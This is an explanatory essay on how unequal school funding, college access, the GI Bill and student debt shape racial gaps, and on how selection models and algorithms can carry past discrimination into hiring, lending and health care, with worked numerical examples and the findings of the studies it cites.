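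Two research teams found that federal aid during the COVID-19 pandemic raised test scores, according to Chalkbeat's *Federal COVID relief dollars improved student test scores, two new studies find* (2024). Chalkbeat also reported on a study of districts that received extra aid because of a quirk in the formula. Those districts appear to have cut property taxes instead of spending more on pupils, and achievement did not change.

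A more hostile criticism concerns the choice of studies. The Heritage Foundation (2023), a conservative think tank, publicised a report by an expert witness named Greene, who compared six versions of Jackson's review prepared for different court cases. Greene found that for 22 of 37 studies, Jackson had changed his decision about whether to include the study or how to describe its result. This is a reason to be cautious about any one version, although it is normal to revise a review as new work appears. Hanushek and Handel made their own choices and found a larger average effect, so Jackson's choices probably did not create the result.

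In 1996 the economist Jeff Grogger asked whether schools explained why young Black workers' wages had fallen further behind white workers' after 1980. He found that measured school inputs explained little of the trend. Jackson and colleagues reply that Grogger, like Coleman, relied on ordinary differences in spending, which bias estimates towards finding no effect. But his conclusion could be right even if money matters as much as they think. The gap in resources between Black and white schools had narrowed a great deal by the time these workers were at school, and a small or shrinking gap can't explain much of a widening gap in pay. Any account of wages since 1980 also needs other causes, such as changes in which skills employers pay for.

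### From a funding gap to an income gap

These estimates allow a rough calculation of how much of an income gap a funding gap could produce. One example is a 5% funding shortfall in each of the twelve school years, which is about the gap between mostly white and mostly non-white districts in 2015–16 after adjusting for local wages. In Rothstein and Schanzenbach's data, Black adults earned an average of $23,229 a year and white adults $35,646, a gap of 35%.

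| Estimate used | Pay lost from a 5% shortfall | Share of the 35% gap |
|---|---|---|
| Early reforms, all children | 3.6% | 10% |
| Early reforms, poor children | 4.8% | 14% |
| Early reforms, poor children, lowest plausible | 0.4% | 1% |
| Early reforms, poor children, highest plausible | 9.0% | 26% |
| Reforms since 1990, all children | 3.1% | 9% |

The last row assumes a typical district had $11,000 per pupil, so the extra $839 was an increase of 7.6%. It also assumes thirteen years of exposure, from kindergarten to twelfth grade. The other rows apply effects on hourly wages to annual earnings, which also depend on how many hours people work and whether they have a job.

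A funding gap of this size could account for roughly a tenth of the racial gap in earnings, and quite possibly for much less or up to a quarter. Even a tenth is probably too high, because the 5% is the difference between the whitest and least white districts, and the average Black child and the average white child go to schools whose funding differs by less than that.

The loss can be larger for one person. The hypothetical applicant from the first section earns $46,000. If her school had 10% less money than it should have had throughout her childhood, the estimate for poor children implies that she would be earning about $4,400 more with full funding. The plausible range is from less than $400 to more than $8,000.

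The method doesn't work for the segregated era. Applied to the 1930 spending gap of $9 against $61, the 7.25% estimate predicts that Black men earned about a quarter of what white men did, but they actually earned a little under 60%. The estimate is based on modest changes to modern budgets and can't be extended to a sevenfold difference. Carruthers and Wanamaker's simulation is the better guide for that period, and in it unequal schools explain between a third and a half of the earnings gap.

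The method is also hard to apply to funding relative to need. Baker and Losen estimate that districts where most children are poor would need about double their budgets, and no reform in these studies raised funding by close to that much.

Most of the earnings gap between Black and white Americans therefore has other sources. One may be the schooling of earlier generations, since the calculation counts only spending at a person's own school, not what her parents lost because of their schools.

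## How does unequal schooling reach college and the next generation?

A school's budget affects what its pupils know at 18. Their opportunities to use that knowledge depend on which colleges will admit them and how much their parents can pay. Southern law long restricted which colleges students could attend based on their race, and the families it held back had less to spend on their children.

### Colleges for Black students

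In 1862 Congress gave the states federal land to sell in support of public colleges, which became known as land-grant universities. Southern states kept Black students out of theirs. The Second Morrill Act of 1890 denied federal money to any state that did so, unless it ran a separate college for Black students and divided the funds equitably. Southern and border states founded 17 such colleges in response. By the 1940s, Black students in the South had about 100 colleges open to them, including private ones.

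*Closing the Gap or Widening the Divide* (Turner and Bound, 2002) describes most of these colleges as small and poor. Nearly half had fewer than 250 students in 1945. None had an accredited engineering programme or awarded doctorates. In 1943–44, white institutions accounted for more than 94% of spending by the South's public colleges. By 1952 most Southern state universities admitted some Black students, but those in Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Mississippi and South Carolina still admitted none.

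Under a 1937 law, Tennessee sent Black students to graduate schools elsewhere instead of admitting them to its own, and took the cost out of the budget of its Black university, now Tennessee State University, according to Tennessee Lookout and WPLN News' *How Much Has Tennessee State University Been Underfunded* (2025).

Unequal funding outlasted legal segregation. In September 2023 the US secretaries of education and agriculture wrote to 16 governors about the gap in state funding between each state's Black land-grant university and its older, originally white one. Their departments had calculated the gap from records for 1987 to 2020. For each year, they multiplied the difference in state funding per student by the number of students at the Black university, then added up the yearly amounts in 2020 dollars.

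States underfunded their Black land-grant universities by over $12 billion, according to USDA's *Secretaries of Education, Agriculture Call on Governors to Equitably Fund Land-Grant HBCUs* (2023). The state figures listed by NEA (2025), a teachers' union, add up to $13.1 billion and range from $172 million in Kentucky to about $2 billion each in Florida, North Carolina and Tennessee. Of the 18 states with both a Black and a predominantly white land-grant university, only Delaware and Ohio had given the Black one at least as much per student.

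Some state politicians dismissed the figures as political, and a North Carolina legislator objected that the universities are too different to compare. He is partly right, because the older universities have more laboratories and doctoral programmes, which are expensive, but the states had a large say in which universities got those programmes. A committee of Tennessee's legislature counted only the state money that should have matched federal land-grant funds, and found that the state owed Tennessee State between $150 million and $544 million for 1957 to 2007, not adjusted for inflation. The legislature later budgeted $250 million for the university.

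Courts have not treated the funding gap as proof of discrimination. In January 2024 a judge dismissed a suit by Florida A&M students, finding that they could not trace the state's funding formula to legal segregation. Maryland settled a similar dispute over four Black universities for $577 million in 2021, according to BET.

The federal totals leave out the whole segregated era because the U.S. Department of Education's records go back only about 30 years, as it told governors in a second round of letters (U.S. Department of Education, 2025). The totals do cover people who are applying for loans and jobs now, since someone who started college at 18 between 1987 and 2020 is between 24 and 57 in 2026. The departments measured the funding shortfall but did not estimate how much it reduced what students learned or later earned.

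### The GI Bill

The GI Bill of 1944 paid for veterans of the Second World War to go to college, with up to $500 a year for tuition and a monthly allowance. Its text made no distinction by race. Turner and Bound measured its effect by comparing men born a few years apart. Comparing veterans with other men would have been misleading, because the armed forces had rejected many who could not read. A man born in 1923 was much more likely to have served than one born in 1928, but the two were otherwise similar. If the older men got more college education than the long-run trend predicted, the likely cause was military service and its benefits.

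White men gained about 0.14 years of college from military service. Black men born outside the South gained 0.3 to 0.4 years, and their chance of finishing college rose by 6 to 8 percentage points. For Black men born in the South, the estimated gain was indistinguishable from zero. Many veterans wanted to attend Southern Black colleges but couldn't get in. A survey of 21 of these colleges found that they had turned away 55% of veteran applicants for lack of space, compared with about 28% at all American colleges.

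Althoff and Szerman (2026), in *Blindly Discriminating*, also compared men on either side of the age cutoff for service, and estimated a larger gain for white men, whose college completion rate roughly doubled from 9% to more than 18%. Black men had no comparable gain. Many more of them completed vocational training instead, but it barely raised their pay. Investigators at the time found that hundreds of vocational schools were fraudulent.

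Turner and Bound put most weight on the shortage of college places, while Althoff and Szerman emphasise local officials who steered Black veterans away from college. To test their explanation, Althoff and Szerman reweighted the white veterans to match the Black veterans' pre-war education, income and location, and the racial gap barely shrank. This doesn't rule out a shortage of places, because a Black veteran in Georgia could not apply to the state university that was open to a white veteran from the same town. Their better evidence is that Black veterans gained nothing even in Southern states with many Black colleges.

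### Parents' income and the most selective colleges

Money still affects who gets into some colleges. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders*, linked admissions records from several colleges to tax records and scores on the SAT and ACT admission tests. Children from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely as middle-class children with comparable scores to attend an "Ivy-Plus" college (the eight Ivy League colleges, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago).

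A third of this gap arises because rich students apply more often and are more likely to accept an offer. The other two thirds comes from admissions decisions, because colleges favour the children of former students, recruit athletes, and give weight to non-academic credentials. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023) note in an earlier summary that athletes tend to come from richer families and that pupils at private schools serving affluent families tend to get higher non-academic ratings. None of the three factors is associated with better outcomes after college. Chetty and colleagues found no such admissions advantage for rich applicants at the leading public universities.

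"Diversifying Society's Leaders?" estimates the effect of attending an Ivy-Plus college by comparing similar applicants on waiting lists, where admission depends partly on chance. Attending one instead of an average leading public university raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50% and almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm. The effect on average earnings was much smaller.

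The study shows that the name of a prestigious college on a CV partly reflects the parents' income, so an employer who favours such names is partly rewarding that income. Because the study is about income, it doesn't measure how much of the racial gap in college attendance comes from the colleges' admissions preferences. Few students attend Ivy-Plus colleges. The study also compares students with equal test scores, so it leaves out any effect of poor schools on the scores themselves.

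### The same degree with more debt

Two graduates with the same degree and salary can have very different finances because their families differ in wealth, meaning what they own minus what they owe. Althoff notes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that the average Black American has less than a fifth of the wealth of the average white American. Parents with savings can pay tuition that other students have to borrow, and help with loan repayments if a graduate loses a job.

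*Black-white disparity in student loan debt more than triples after graduation* (Scott-Clayton and Li, 2016) follows 2008 bachelor's degree recipients for four years. It uses survey data linked to federal loan records, which are more reliable than people's memory of what they owe. Its average debt figures include graduates who never borrowed.

| | Black graduates | White graduates |
|---|---|---|
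| Debt at graduation | $23,420 | $16,046 |
| Debt four years later | $52,726 | $28,006 |
| Owe more on undergraduate loans than at graduation | 48% | 17% |
| Defaulted within four years | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| Enrolled in a graduate degree | 47% | 38% |
| Earned a graduate degree | 23% | 22% |

The student debt gap grew from about $7,400 to about $24,700. Graduate school borrowing accounts for $11,094 of the $24,700. Another $6,252 comes from slower repayment, which lets interest build up faster than borrowers pay it off. Among 1993 graduates, the gap after four years was less than $2,000 in 2012 dollars.

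Some graduate borrowing may be a good investment, since graduate degrees raise earnings on average, and by more for Black students. But 28% of Black graduate students were at for-profit institutions, compared with 9% of white ones, and the table shows that Black students' higher enrolment had not yet led to more degrees. The 2008 graduates also entered a very bad job market. Four years later, 72% of Black graduates had jobs, compared with 83% of white graduates.

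Differences in parents' income and education do not explain the debt gap between Black and white students, according to Scott-Clayton and Li. Brookings' *Racial disparities in education debt burden among low- and moderate-income households* similarly estimates that Black students from such households take on $7,721 more debt than white students from similar ones. Wealth probably explains more of the gap than income does, but not all of it. Scott-Clayton and Li cite two studies that still found a gap at age 25 after also accounting for family wealth, so what happens at college and in the job market must also matter.

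Suppose the hypothetical applicant, who earns $46,000, has a white former classmate with the same degree and salary, and each owes the average amount for their group four years after graduation. Her debt is 115% of her annual pay and his is 61%. A lender that considers debt relative to income will prefer him, although they have the same degree and salary.

### How long the disadvantage lasts

Measuring how far disadvantage passes down a family requires records that follow the family for generations. Althoff and Reichardt (2024) built such records for Black Americans in *Jim Crow and Black Economic Progress After Slavery*. The censuses of 1850 and 1860 named only free people, so a Black man whose ancestors appeared in them came from a family that was free before the Civil War. If his ancestors did not appear and came from a slave state, the family was almost certainly enslaved until 1865.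 Althoff and Reichardt matched men between censuses by name, birth year and birthplace, and linked sons to fathers who lived in the same household. Their 1940 sample has about 165,000 men.

In 1940, Black families who had been free before the Civil War were still well ahead of those freed in 1865, but among families from the same state, the date of freedom no longer made any difference. The gap persisted because most families freed in 1865 were in the Lower South, where states later adopted the harshest Jim Crow regimes, the laws and practices that segregated Black people and kept them from voting until the 1960s. This helps explain Sacerdote's finding that the descendants of enslaved people caught up with other Black families within two generations, since the direct effect of slavery did fade, even though new discrimination fell hardest on the same families.

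Harsh states might also have had worse soil or weaker economies, so Althoff and Reichardt compared families freed on either side of a state border. Enslaved people could not choose where they lived, so more ambitious families are unlikely to have settled on one side. By 1940, men whose families were freed in Louisiana had 1.2 fewer years of schooling than men whose families were freed a few miles away in Texas, where the Jim Crow regime was milder. Across all the borders where regimes differed strongly, the difference was 0.6 years, or about a tenth of the average Black man's schooling. Literacy did not differ before Jim Crow, and white families on the harsher side did not fall behind.

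The border comparison shows that state regimes mattered, but it is weaker evidence about schools in particular. A third of the Jim Crow laws that Althoff and Reichardt collected concerned education, and the quality of Black schools dropped sharply at the same borders. But states with bad Black schools also did most to stop Black citizens from voting, so the comparison can't cleanly separate the effects of schooling from those of voting restrictions. Harsher regimes also did not significantly reduce men's wage income in 1940, though they did make men more likely to be farmers.

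The best evidence about schools is in an earlier version of the paper, the May 2023 working paper, in which Althoff and Reichardt (2023) used the Rosenwald schools described in the previous section. They estimated that access to a Rosenwald school closed 80% of the education gap caused by a strict Jim Crow regime. Access added 0.9 years of schooling in the harshest states and 0.3 years overall, and raised college completion among the pupils' own children by 40%. The published article's section on education omits this estimate and relies on the laws and on school quality at the borders. The 80% estimate is therefore promising but not settled, especially since Mohammed and Mohnen's estimate for the same schools shrank under a stricter comparison.

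Althoff and Reichardt used surnames to compare present-day Black families whose ancestors were freed in 1865 with those whose ancestors were freed earlier. "Freedman" was absent from the 1860 census but noticeably present in 1870, when the census included everybody, so a Black family with that name probably gained its freedom in 1865. "Du Bois" became ten times rarer among Black families between the two censuses, which suggests that families with that name were freed earlier. The researchers gave a credit bureau the probability that each surname belonged to a family freed in 1865, and the bureau matched these probabilities to its files for March 2023. Families freed in 1865 are still behind those freed earlier, by almost half as much as Black Americans as a whole are behind white Americans. The bureau estimates people's race and income rather than observing them, so the size of the gap is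 less certain than its existence.

### Parents' schooling in an applicant's file

The previous section's calculation counted only the budget of a person's own school, so it shows no disadvantage for a Black applicant who went to the same school as her white competitors. But if segregated schooling left her parents with less income and savings, she may have gone to a cheaper college and taken on more debt, and both can appear in her file.

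Althoff and Szerman's study of the GI Bill estimates how large such an inheritance can be. They traced veterans' sons to their adult addresses between 1990 and 2025 and estimated the sons' income and education from those of people of the same race in their neighbourhoods. By this measure, the GI Bill widened the college gap between white and Black sons by 5 percentage points, or 47%, and the income gap by 11%. Neighbourhoods are a rough guide to individuals, but the effect on income is about as large as that of the 5% school funding shortfall in the previous section, and it comes from a single programme that ended before most of today's applicants were born. Part of the effect is an advantage in white applicants' files, since the sons of eligible white veterans lived in neighbourhoods where the median income was $3,252 higher than for the sons of white men born too late to qualify.

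## What does a selection model do with these inputs?

A selector needs a rule that turns a person's income, degrees and test scores into a decision, and the simplest rule is a cutoff. An invented example with two groups and one test score shows what a cutoff does when the groups had unequal schooling, and why people can disagree about whether the rule is biased after seeing the same results.

In both group A and group B, potential follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.8 (variance is a measure of spread, the square of the standard deviation). The selector can't observe potential, so it uses a test score instead. The score equals potential plus random noise, such as luck on the day, with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.2. Members of group B went to worse schools, which lowered each of their scores by 0.5. The selector doesn't know which group anyone belongs to and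 accepts everyone who scores at least 1.

The two variances add up to 1, so group A's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the cutoff is one standard deviation above their average. On a bell curve, 15.9% of A members score above that point and pass. Group B's average score is −0.5, so the same cutoff is 1.5 standard deviations above it and 6.7% of B members pass, which is 0.42 times group A's rate.

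The difference is larger for two able people with the same potential of 1. The person from group A has an expected score of 1, exactly at the cutoff, and passes half the time. The person from group B has an expected score of 0.5 and needs at least 0.5 points of luck to pass. Luck has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so that happens 13% of the time.

A shortfall of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but modern funding gaps are likely to cause a far smaller one. Jackson and Mackevicius estimate that spending $1,000 more per pupil for four years raises scores by about 0.03 standard deviations. With a shortfall of 0.05, group B's selection rate would be 14.7%, slightly below group A's.

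### Three readings of the same scores

Whether the cutoff treats group B unfairly depends partly on what the schools did to its members and partly on what the selector wants to know. We can see this by working out how well two people who both score exactly 1, one from each group, will perform if selected.

A high score usually reflects both high potential and good luck. In this example, potential accounts for 80% of the variance in scores, so the best guess of a person's potential is 80% of the distance between their score and their group's average score. The person from group A scored 1 point above their group's average, so their expected potential is 0.8. The person from group B scored 1.5 points above their group's average, so their expected potential is 1.2.

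Suppose first that poor schooling lowered only the scores, perhaps because the test covered material that group B's schools never taught and the job doesn't require. Performance then depends only on potential, and the person from group B will perform better on average than the person from group A (1.2 versus 0.8). The cutoff is too strict for group B, even for the selector's own purposes.

Now suppose that poor schooling also lowered real skill by 0.5. Group B's average skill is then −0.5, and the person who scored 1 has an expected skill of −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7. The person from group A with the same score has an expected skill of 0.8, so the score slightly overstates group B's skill relative to group A's. The person from group B had to beat their group's average by more to score 1, so more of the score came from luck, on average 0.3 points compared with 0.2 for the person from group A.

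Finally, suppose the schooling did lower real skill, but a college, or an employer with a long training programme, wants to know how good people will be once they have caught up. The target is then potential, and the person from group B is again ahead by 0.4.

| What the schooling did, and what the selector wants to predict | Expected result at a score of 1, group A | Expected result at a score of 1, group B |
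|---|---|---|
| Lowered scores only; performance now | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Lowered scores and skill; performance now | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Lowered scores and skill; performance after catching up | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Each row is a case of *differential prediction*, meaning that average later performance at the same score differs between groups. A model without information about group membership must give everyone with the same score the same prediction. If the schooling lowered only scores, and the developer fits the model to equal numbers from each group, the prediction at a score of 1 will be about 0.94, which is too high for group A and too low for group B. If the schooling lowered skill as well, the prediction will be about 0.77, a little too low for group A and a little too high for group B.

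Most reports of a model's accuracy would not show any of this. The correlation between score and performance within each group is 0.89 in every row of the table, so a developer who checked each group separately would find that the score predicts performance equally well for both.

### Why accuracy cannot reveal the cause

A developer who compares the groups can tell whether the score understates group B's performance, but not where a gap in skill came from. Suppose that group B's schools were as good as group A's, and that its members are 0.5 points less skilled on average because they are younger and have less experience. The scores and later results would be the same as in the case where poor schools lowered their skill. The developer would get the same model with the same accuracy, even though discrimination caused the gap in only one of the two cases.

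Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain in a 2020 *Nature* article that many causal models can produce the same data set, so researchers usually can't identify the right one from the data alone. The article is reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Researchers also need experiments, outside knowledge and explicit assumptions. For school funding, studies like the ones on court orders provide that outside evidence.

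The inference also fails in the other direction. If group B does better than its scores predict, the test may be biased against it, or its members may have received better training after selection. The next section covers which of these patterns real admission tests show.

### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

The selector in the example treats people with equal scores equally, but equally able people have very different chances of being selected. Bohren and colleagues designed their definitions to describe both facts. They start with a *reference qualification*, the characteristic a researcher chooses for judging whether two people are equal.

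- *Direct discrimination* is a difference in how a selector treats two people whose files are identical and who differ only in group membership.
- *Total discrimination* is the average difference in treatment between members of two groups who have the same reference qualification.
- *Systemic discrimination* is the part of total discrimination that would remain if the selector applied one group's decision rule to both groups. It arises because discrimination elsewhere changed what is in the files.

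Economists sometimes use other names. According to the survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), direct discrimination corresponds to "ex-post" discrimination and total discrimination to "ex-ante" discrimination.

In the example there is no direct discrimination, because everyone faces the same cutoff. If the reference qualification is potential, total discrimination against a person with a potential of 1 is 50% − 13% = 37 percentage points, and all of it is systemic. Other reference qualifications give other answers:

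| Two people count as equal if they have the same | Chance of selection, group A | Chance of selection, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score, of 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Potential, of 1 | 50% | 13% |
| Present skill, of 1, if schooling lowered only scores | 50% | 13% |
| Present skill, of 1, if schooling lowered skill too | 50% | 50% |

People may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the rule discriminates, because they disagree about whether skills someone would have had with better schooling should count as a qualification.

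Research on lending involves the same choice. *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school, describes a study by three Federal Reserve economists of mortgage lending in 2018 and 2019. They compared applicants with similar credit scores and debts, and found far less discrimination than a study of applications from 1990 had. This is good evidence that lenders have become fairer to applicants with similar files, but the comparison leaves out any effect of past discrimination on the credit scores and debts themselves.

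If a selector does discriminate directly, direct and systemic discrimination add up to the total gap, but there is more than one way to divide it between them. Suppose the selector learns who belongs to group B and demands a score of 1.2 from them. A person from group B with a potential of 1 now has a 6% chance, 44 points below the equivalent person from group A. The stricter cutoff lowers the group B person's chance by 7 points, which is one measure of direct discrimination. Another is the 17 points that the group A person would lose under the same cutoff. This loss is larger because more of group A's scores are near the cutoff. Bohren and colleagues suggest averaging the two measures, which gives about 12 points of direct and 32 points of systemic discrimination.

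Bohren and colleagues call systemic discrimination *informational* if poor schooling lowers only the score, and *technological* if it lowers skill. Both probably occur. According to Chicago Booth, the economists Erik Hurst, Yona Rubinstein and Kazuatsu Shimizu studied why fewer Black men than white men work in jobs that need abstract thinking. They attribute about half of the gap to skills that Black men already lacked as teenagers and half to discrimination.

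### How a lost first job affects the second

In practice, several selectors act in sequence, and each one's decision becomes an input for the next. Researchers usually measure discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications that are identical except for the name, but this detects only how one employer treats one application. Bohren and colleagues developed the *iterated audit* to follow the effect of discrimination through two rounds of selection.

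They applied for entry-level jobs at large American car-parts and car-sales companies. An earlier study had found the largest racial gap in that sector. Some of their fictitious applicants had no work experience and others had held one similar job nearby. They used distinctively white names for some applicants and distinctively Black names for others, and counted how often an employer called back:

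| | White name | Black name |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% |

Employers discriminated much more among beginners than among applicants with experience. Missing out on a first job is therefore worse for a Black applicant, who would have gained about 14 percentage points from having one, compared with about 5 points for a white applicant. (With about 1,000 applications, the evidence that experience narrows the racial gap is only borderline significant.)

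How many applicants miss out depends on how many jobs there are. Bohren and colleagues counted local openings, and the typical place had eight. They also surveyed 107 hiring managers, who reported that 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer. A rough calculation shows how these numbers combine, if every applicant tries for all eight jobs and the employers decide independently:

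1. A white beginner's chance of an offer from any one employer is 25.6% × 55%, or about 14%. A Black beginner's is about 7%.
2. The chance of at least one offer from eight employers is then about 70% for the white applicant and 45% for the Black applicant.
3. In the second round, some applicants of each race have experience and others don't. Employers call back about 29% of the white applicants and 19% of the Black ones, a gap of 10 points.
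4. If Black applicants had got first jobs as often as white ones, employers would have called back about 23% of them.

On this calculation, the lost first jobs cause about a third of the gap in the second round. Bohren and colleagues' estimate is higher. They find that nearly half of total discrimination in the second round is systemic at the typical number of openings, so an ordinary audit of experienced applicants would miss that part. The first round has the largest effect when there is a moderate number of openings, because hardly anyone has experience when there are very few and nearly everyone gets some when there are very many.

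These numbers can't be generalised to the whole labour market. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies and found an average racial gap in contact rates of 2.1 percentage points, much smaller than the gaps among car companies. The audit is also about work experience rather than schooling. But a college place is like a first job in that people who are refused it lack a credential that later selectors value.

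An earlier iterated audit, described in *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit* (Imas 2023), tested whether it helps to tell selectors about past discrimination. Bohren and colleagues asked 208 hiring managers to rate fictitious applicants for an entry-level job. Some applicants had white names and work histories typical of white applicants, some had Black names and those same histories, and some had Black names and the thinner histories that discrimination by employers tends to produce. Before the managers rated anyone, the researchers told them about this discrimination and how it had affected the histories. The managers rated Black and white applicants with the same histories about equally, but they rated the Black applicants with thinner histories about 20% of a standard deviation lower than the white applicants.

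This suggests that attaching a warning about unequal opportunities to an applicant's file would do little to help the applicant. It doesn't prove that the managers reasoned badly, because work experience can make people better at a job, whatever the reason others lack it.

### Recommendation letters

Work experience can easily be listed as a variable, but a model that reads text can pick up past discrimination that no column of data shows. Bohren and colleagues tested this with recommendation letters for science and engineering jobs, where earlier research had found that letters describe men and women in different terms.

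They gave a language model identical CVs with male or female names and had it write the letters. The letters for men used language such as "independently spearheaded", and the ones for women used language such as "reliably developed". Then 296 hiring managers rated applicants on how likely they were to recommend them for the next stage, and estimated their hourly wage. The managers saw three kinds of application:

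- a man's name with a letter written for a man
- a woman's name with the same letter, after the researchers had changed only the name and pronouns
- a woman's name with a letter written for a woman

Women with the letters written for women scored 0.29 standard deviations lower than men on hiring and 0.31 lower on wages. Women with the men's letters did about as well as men, so almost all of the gap came from the wording of the letters.

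The researchers then took the usual approach of controlling for the suspect variables. They scored each letter for language about ability, leadership, independence and standing out, and added these scores to a regression, but the gap hardly changed. The wording mattered in ways that the traits identified by earlier studies didn't capture. Deleting the obviously gendered words from a text, or the obviously racial inputs from a file, may therefore not remove the problem.

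A language model wrote the letters, and human referees might write differently. The experiment shows how an earlier decision can affect a later one through text, but it was about gender and gives no estimate for race or schooling.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The comparisons so far assume that the selector eventually finds out how well people really perform. In practice it has only a record of performance, such as a supervisor's rating, which can also be distorted.

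In the example, suppose that poor schooling lowered only group B's scores, so its members perform as well as their potential allows. Suppose also that supervisors rate every member of group B 0.5 too low. At a score of 1, a person from group B performs at 1.2 but gets an average rating of 0.7, while a person from group A performs at 0.8 and gets a rating of 0.8. The developer would see the same data if poor schools had lowered group B's skill. After checking for differential prediction, the developer would conclude that the test slightly overstates group B's performance, when it actually understates it by 0.4.

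The best-known real case comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. By industry estimates, companies applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The developer wanted to find the sickest patients but trained the model to predict health care costs, which are easier to measure. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on white patients who were equally ill.

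As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The model predicted costs well, so testing its accuracy against costs would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it because they also had medical records that showed signs of uncontrolled illness.

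According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the result with data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a better target. The new target, which combined predicted costs with the number of active chronic conditions, reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The problem would be harder to fix in lending or hiring if the company had no second measure, like the medical records, to check its outcomes against.

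### How selection changes the next round of data

Selection affects both applicants and the data the selector collects about them. In the example, suppose selected people get training that raises their later scores by 0.5, and everyone then applies elsewhere with the same cutoff and fresh luck. A person with a potential of 1 has a 68% chance of passing the second time if they are from group A and an 18% chance if they are from group B. The gap grows from 37 to 50 percentage points, though both chances rise by the same proportion.

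The selector's decisions also change the data it collects. If 1,000 people from each group apply, the selector accepts 159 from group A and 67 from group B, and sees the later performance of only those people. Another 92 members of group B scored between 0.5 and 1. If poor schooling lowered their scores but not their ability, most of them would have performed at least as well as the people from group A accepted near the cutoff. Because the selector rejected them, it has no record of how they would have performed. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

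In an appendix to the 2024 draft of their study, Bohren and colleagues report a laboratory experiment on how missing records affect able people. "Recruiters" saw workers' test scores and chose 64% of the men and 36% of the women, though men and women had performed equally well. "Hiring managers" then decided about each worker, but saw the test score only if a recruiter had chosen that worker.

Among workers with high scores, managers hired men 24 percentage points more often than women. Direct discrimination by the managers accounted for 15 points, and the other 9 came from the missing scores. Among workers with low scores, the gap was only 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. When a strong worker's score is missing, she loses the evidence that would have got her hired, while a weak worker loses little and may even gain. Bohren and colleagues note that borrowers can be in the same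 position if past refusals have left them with less credit history to show that they repay.

### Does a more accurate model help?

Some economists think that these problems call for better prediction, including the use of group membership, and that deliberately limiting a model will make things worse. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a developer who cares about fairness should still build the most accurate model possible, using race if it helps, and that the selector can then pursue fairness by setting different cutoffs for different groups. In their college admissions example, including race improved both fairness and the quality of the admitted class.

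In the example with groups A and B, this works if poor schooling lowered only scores. A model with information about group membership will then predict the same performance for a person from group B who scores 0.5 as for a person from group A who scores 1. A selector who requires that level of performance will accept 15.9% of both groups. The extra people from group B have an expected performance of at least 0.8, the level the selector already accepts from group A. If the selector has only as many places as before, it can raise the required level equally for both groups, and the people it accepts will perform better on average than before.

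If poor schooling also lowered skill, the same approach reduces group B's chances. Its members would then need a score of about 1.13 to match the expected performance of a person from group A who scores 1, and the selector would accept 5.2% of them instead of 6.7%. The selector could still equalize the selection rates by lowering group B's cutoff to 0.5, but a person from group B at that cutoff has an expected present skill of 0.3, compared with 0.8 for a person from group A at group A's cutoff. The advantage of Kleinberg and colleagues' approach is that the selector can see this gap in expected skill and decide whether equal rates, or the chance that people will catch up, justify it. Whether the law allows a selector to use race in either step is a separate question.

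Rambachan and Roth (2019) show mathematically in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on the decisions of prejudiced people can reverse their prejudice instead of reproducing it, an effect they call *bias reversal*. Under certain conditions, the more prejudiced the people were, the more favourable the model is to the group they disliked.

A small example shows why. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for loans with identical files. In both groups, half of the applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 70% chance, so the average is 80%. A loan officer can tell them apart in an interview but doesn't record what he learns. He lends to everyone from group A, but only to the better half of group B. A developer can train a model on his records in several ways:

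| What the developer trains the model to predict | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, using only people who got loans | 80% | 90% |
| Repayment, counting refused applicants as failures | 80% | 45% |
| The loan officer's decision | 100% | 50% |

The officer is equally prejudiced in every row. If the developer uses only the people who got loans, the model will favour group B, because the prejudiced officer lent only to group B's best applicants. If the developer counts refusals as failures, or trains the model to copy the officer, the model will be biased against group B. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model for new student loans was trained in this last way. Rambachan and Roth cite several studies that describe training on past human decisions as common in automated hiring.

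Bias reversal can occur only if the developer trains the model on real outcomes, the earlier selectors knew something that is not in the data, and they held the disliked group to a higher standard. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the outcome is recorded without bias, which was not true of the health care model. In their main version, the model uses race as an input. A model without race could pass on the advantage only through other inputs that differ between the groups.

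Their result also concerns prejudice in the selector's own past decisions. In the example with groups A and B, the selector was never prejudiced. It applied one cutoff to everyone, and group B's lower selection rate came entirely from what schools did before anyone applied. Training on the outcomes of people the selector accepted can correct a score that understates their performance, but it can't supply skills that worse schools failed to teach.

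## Do test scores and grades measure ability or opportunity?

If two fourteen-year-olds take a French vocabulary test, one after five years of lessons and the other after none, the test will show accurately how much French each knows, but almost nothing about which is better at learning languages. Similarly, school grades and admission tests can accurately measure the skill a person has developed and still be a poor guide to what she could have learned in a better school.

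Social scientists call a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or poverty, a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it stands for. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many unfair algorithms do harm because their developers confuse the two. The health care model that measured patients' needs by their costs is one of their examples. They split construct validity into several questions, and four of them apply directly to test scores:

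- *Content validity*: does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? Income, for example, is an incomplete measure of social status, because an artist may have a large fortune and a small income.
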